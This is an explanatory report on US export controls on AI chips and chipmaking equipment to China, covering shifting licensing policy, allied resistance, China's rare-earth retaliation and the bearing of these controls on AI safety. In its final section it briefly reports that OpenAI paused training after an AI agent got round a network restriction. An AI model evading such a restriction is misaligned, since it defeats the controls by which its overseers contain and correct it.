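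The chip controls may also have strengthened the Chinese firms that the equipment controls were meant to weaken. Khan and Flynn recommended continued chip sales because of this risk. Nvidia says it held 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and its share fell to 55 per cent in 2025. SMIC earned 90.8 per cent of its record revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from customers in China. Beijing has also pushed its companies to buy Chinese chips, so export controls are not the only cause. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly argues that a ban on DUV machines would speed up Chinese development. ASML would lose sales under such a ban, but Lewis, who did not have that interest, gave the same warning in 2020.

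China's effort would have been large even without export controls. Well before the 2022 controls, Khan and Flynn reported that Beijing planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years and wanted independence by 2030. The controls probably moved some of that money and business towards Chinese equipment, but nobody can observe how fast Chinese toolmakers would have advanced without them.

Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, reported in September that Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than originally planned. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That would be at least four times the total that ChinaTalk estimated China had from all sources, but only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch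 AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

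## Have governments kept the will to use chip controls?

China still relies on foreign machines and memory to make AI chips. This gives the United States and its allies influence over China only while they are willing to withhold those goods, can agree to do so together, and can tolerate China's response.

The Biden administration called export controls a "new strategic asset" that would help keep "as large a lead as possible" over China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). The Trump administration has refused to let Nvidia sell its newest chips to China, but has changed its policy on slightly less advanced ones several times.

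### Why American policy kept changing

On 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving large clusters and the best American models to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security conditions. Allied governments and American AI companies objected that it could weaken competitiveness and innovation, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Nvidia said the rule was based on "doomer science fiction", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

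The Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries the rule had put in a second tier. It also warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and promised a replacement rule, so the government was still committed to some form of chip control.

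The replacement took 18 months. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a National Law Review blog post, argues that BIS scrapped a working rule before it had a new one. Meanwhile, data centres in Malaysia and nearby countries rented chips to Chinese customers. BIS now says this was never legal, because its October 2023 rule already covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China. If BIS is right, it left its ban unenforced for three years.

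The US government reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within about three months. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for sales to China, and Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $15 billion in revenue. In July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Reuters "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", referring to an agreement to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths (GDN Online). On CNBC he gave a different reason, that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology (Fortune, 2025). The two explanations are compatible, but they make it hard to tell whether the government would have allowed the sales without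 Chinese pressure.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the January 2026 rule as necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It said the rule's conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a much looser aim than keeping the largest possible lead, because a small lead would satisfy it.

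### The arguments for selling and against

The dependence argument is that Chinese companies will have less reason to develop and use Chinese chips if they can buy good American ones. According to Quartz, Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead of what Chinese firms could make so that their customers would keep buying American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that Huawei would otherwise spread Chinese standards through emerging markets.

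Khan and Flynn also favoured selling China finished chips, but only alongside a ban on chipmaking equipment. By 2025 the United States had also cut off chips to China once, which gave China a strong reason to prepare for another cutoff.

Events have mostly contradicted the dependence argument. Tang and Tran write that the policy does not appear to have changed China's push to replace American technology, and they expect the H200 to be a stopgap while Chinese production grows. They also describe reports that Beijing made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips, in a 70:30 ratio, and cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. American officials cannot make Chinese companies depend on a chip if the Chinese government limits how many they buy.

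The strongest argument against selling is that the chips give China something it cannot make in sufficient numbers. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. Lutnick had said that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips. Chinese firms' output in 2026 is probably only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, which supports the committee's view. Sales may therefore add a lot to China's supply, though they would be nearly harmless if China could make enough chips itself.

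Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that selling chips to China also leaves fewer for other customers. He told Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded what TSMC could supply since 2022. Nvidia disputes this. After Huang said in 2025 that "everything is sold out", the company said he meant cloud rentals. Tang and Tran report that American data centres are already retiring H200s, which suggests that older chips are less scarce. But making an H200 still uses factory capacity that could go to a newer chip.

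Congress considered a compromise, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first refusal on chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. According to Eastland, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove it from the final version. The January 2026 rule adopted a weaker form of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

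Revenue is the simplest reason to sell, and the government takes a share. In August 2025 Trump said the government would receive 15 per cent of licensed sales to China, and he raised the share to 25 per cent for the H200. The government collects this share as a tariff, which it can do because the January rule requires the chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China.

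Licensing records released by a House committee show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by that date. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, all the approved chips would cost $22 billion to $31 billion, and a 25 per cent tariff on them would raise $5.5 billion to $7.7 billion. The same tariff on the $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia later reported for the quarter to October would raise about $600 million.

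### How far allies have gone along

The Netherlands has joined several rounds of restrictions, often under American pressure. In 2019 it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It restricted immersion machines in 2023 and 2024, and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* explains that the 2025 rules closely followed American policy but let ASML apply to the Dutch government for its licences. Dutch officials have wanted to make these decisions themselves, even when they agreed with Washington.

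Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has matched the American rules on servicing, so ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still maintain equipment in China's most advanced chip factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Chinese firms also bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The allies have therefore agreed firmly on restricting the machines China needs to catch up with the leaders, but much less firmly on restricting the ones it uses to make Huawei's chips today.

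The MATCH Act is meant to force the allies to do more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China and cover all the factories and subsidiaries of five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. American officials would have 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt equivalent rules. If they failed, the United States would apply its own law to foreign machines that contain American technology.

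The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, calling its reach beyond American territory "unacceptable", according to IO+. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a complete ban on servicing would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Critics in Europe point out that Washington lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales. Their objection is strong, because the Dutch would bear a large cost to slow Chinese chipmaking while the American government earned money from sales of finished chips to China.

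Negotiators have since softened the bill, so that foreign firms would need American permission to service restricted tools instead of facing a ban, but the threat to act alone remains. In 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break either Chinese or American law. Nobody knows yet whether the Dutch and Japanese governments would give way. If the Act became law at the end of December, the deadline would fall between late May and late July 2027, depending on whether the 150 days start immediately or after the 60 days that officials have to list the equipment.

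### China's replies

China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. In April 2025 it introduced export controls on some of them, and Fortune reports that it stopped the exports entirely in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. The United States had started that dispute over trade, but its concessions in July included a chip control. A government that uses a chokepoint in one area can therefore lose it when bargaining over another.

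A second exchange began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which gave any company at least half owned by firms on certain American blacklists the same licence requirements as its owners. In October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea on 30 October, under which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

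Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American one until 10 January 2027, and China extended its own to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension was a limited concession on AI chips, because exporters already needed a licence to sell them to Chinese-owned buyers anywhere. It matters more for other goods that subsidiaries of blacklisted firms buy.

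Chinese pressure has not stopped every new control. One week after the two governments extended the truce, BIS issued its rule on remote access and Southeast Asia. Trump has also repeatedly said China should not get Nvidia's Blackwell chips or the newer Vera Rubin generation. China has used rare earths to win concessions on weaker chips and on blacklisted firms' subsidiaries, but apparently not on the best chips.

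China's limits on purchases of Nvidia chips also weaken American leverage, because a threat to withhold chips means less to a government that is already keeping many of them out. Several leaders of Chinese AI companies have complained of a shortage, but Beijing has in effect accepted slower progress for those companies now in return for less dependence later. Tang and Tran add that every new monitoring condition on American chips gives Beijing another security reason to limit purchases.

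### What stands in December 2026

Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The original bill required Commerce to notify Congress 30 days before it approved certain chip exports, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would have needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. Even so, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, endorsed criticism that the bill would limit Trump's authority, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

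The version that negotiators considered in late 2026 is stronger because it would write the ban into the law itself. Eastland reports that it would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, although Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban a few days earlier. It would also restrict remote access, but would apparently still allow sales of the slower H200. The bill gained momentum in November after news reports linked Huang to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, a step it had previously resisted.

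| Measure | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 chip rule | Allows H200 licences case by case | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| Remote access rule | Licences for data centres that serve restricted customers | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China | Approved for the defence bill, not yet passed |
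| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match American equipment controls | Approved for the defence bill, not yet passed |
| Affiliates Rule | Covers subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | Restrict exports of rare earths and other goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

If the two Acts become law, American policy should become steadier, because a president could not undo them alone. ChinaTalk expects that the MATCH Act would make the equipment controls almost permanent. But Congress can still reverse its position. In 2025 it dropped the GAIN AI Act under pressure from Nvidia and the White House, and a year later it was close to passing tougher restrictions, partly because of an unexpected scandal.

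### Chip controls and the safety of AI at home

Compute-governance researchers did not all have the same goal. Khan and Flynn mainly wanted to preserve the democracies' advantage over China, which the controls have partly done. Shavit wanted a way to check that any developer, including an American one, was obeying rules on training large models. American policy has concentrated on Khan and Flynn's goal.

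The diffusion rule came closest to joining the two, since it offered chips to buyers who met safety and security conditions. The conditions that replaced it mostly concern who uses the chips and whether American customers have enough of them. None limits the capabilities of the models that an approved buyer trains.

American developers face even fewer restrictions. A Malaysian data centre now needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with the computing power of about 750 H100s. An American company can train a model at home on 50 times as many without reporting the run to the federal government, though state laws impose some duties. Federal policy also encourages companies to build more data centres. According to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, Trump signed a law on 3 December 2026 that speeds up approval of energy and infrastructure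 projects, which his officials say will allow more data centres. New data centres must plan how to pay for their extra electricity demand or build their own power supply, which protects household bills.

Developers chose to slow some of their own work in 2026 without any help from chip controls. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It paused more training in September after an agent got round a network restriction, the Press Trust of India reported. To confirm that the chips had stopped training, an outsider would have needed monitoring methods that researchers have so far tested on no more than eight real chips at a time.

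On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these measures limits or tracks compute, even though Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips. In Congress, the draft FRONTIER Act would set minimum safeguards for powerful models and require audits when AI systems help to build new ones. It too would place duties on developers rather than control their supply of chips.

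Export controls might still help safety indirectly. A developer with a lead over its rivals has time to stop and fix a problem, and a two-week pause is short compared with the 4 to 7 months by which Chinese models trail on cyberattack tasks. The benefit depends on how the leader uses that time, and China's lag doesn't reduce competition among American companies, which can all buy the best chips.
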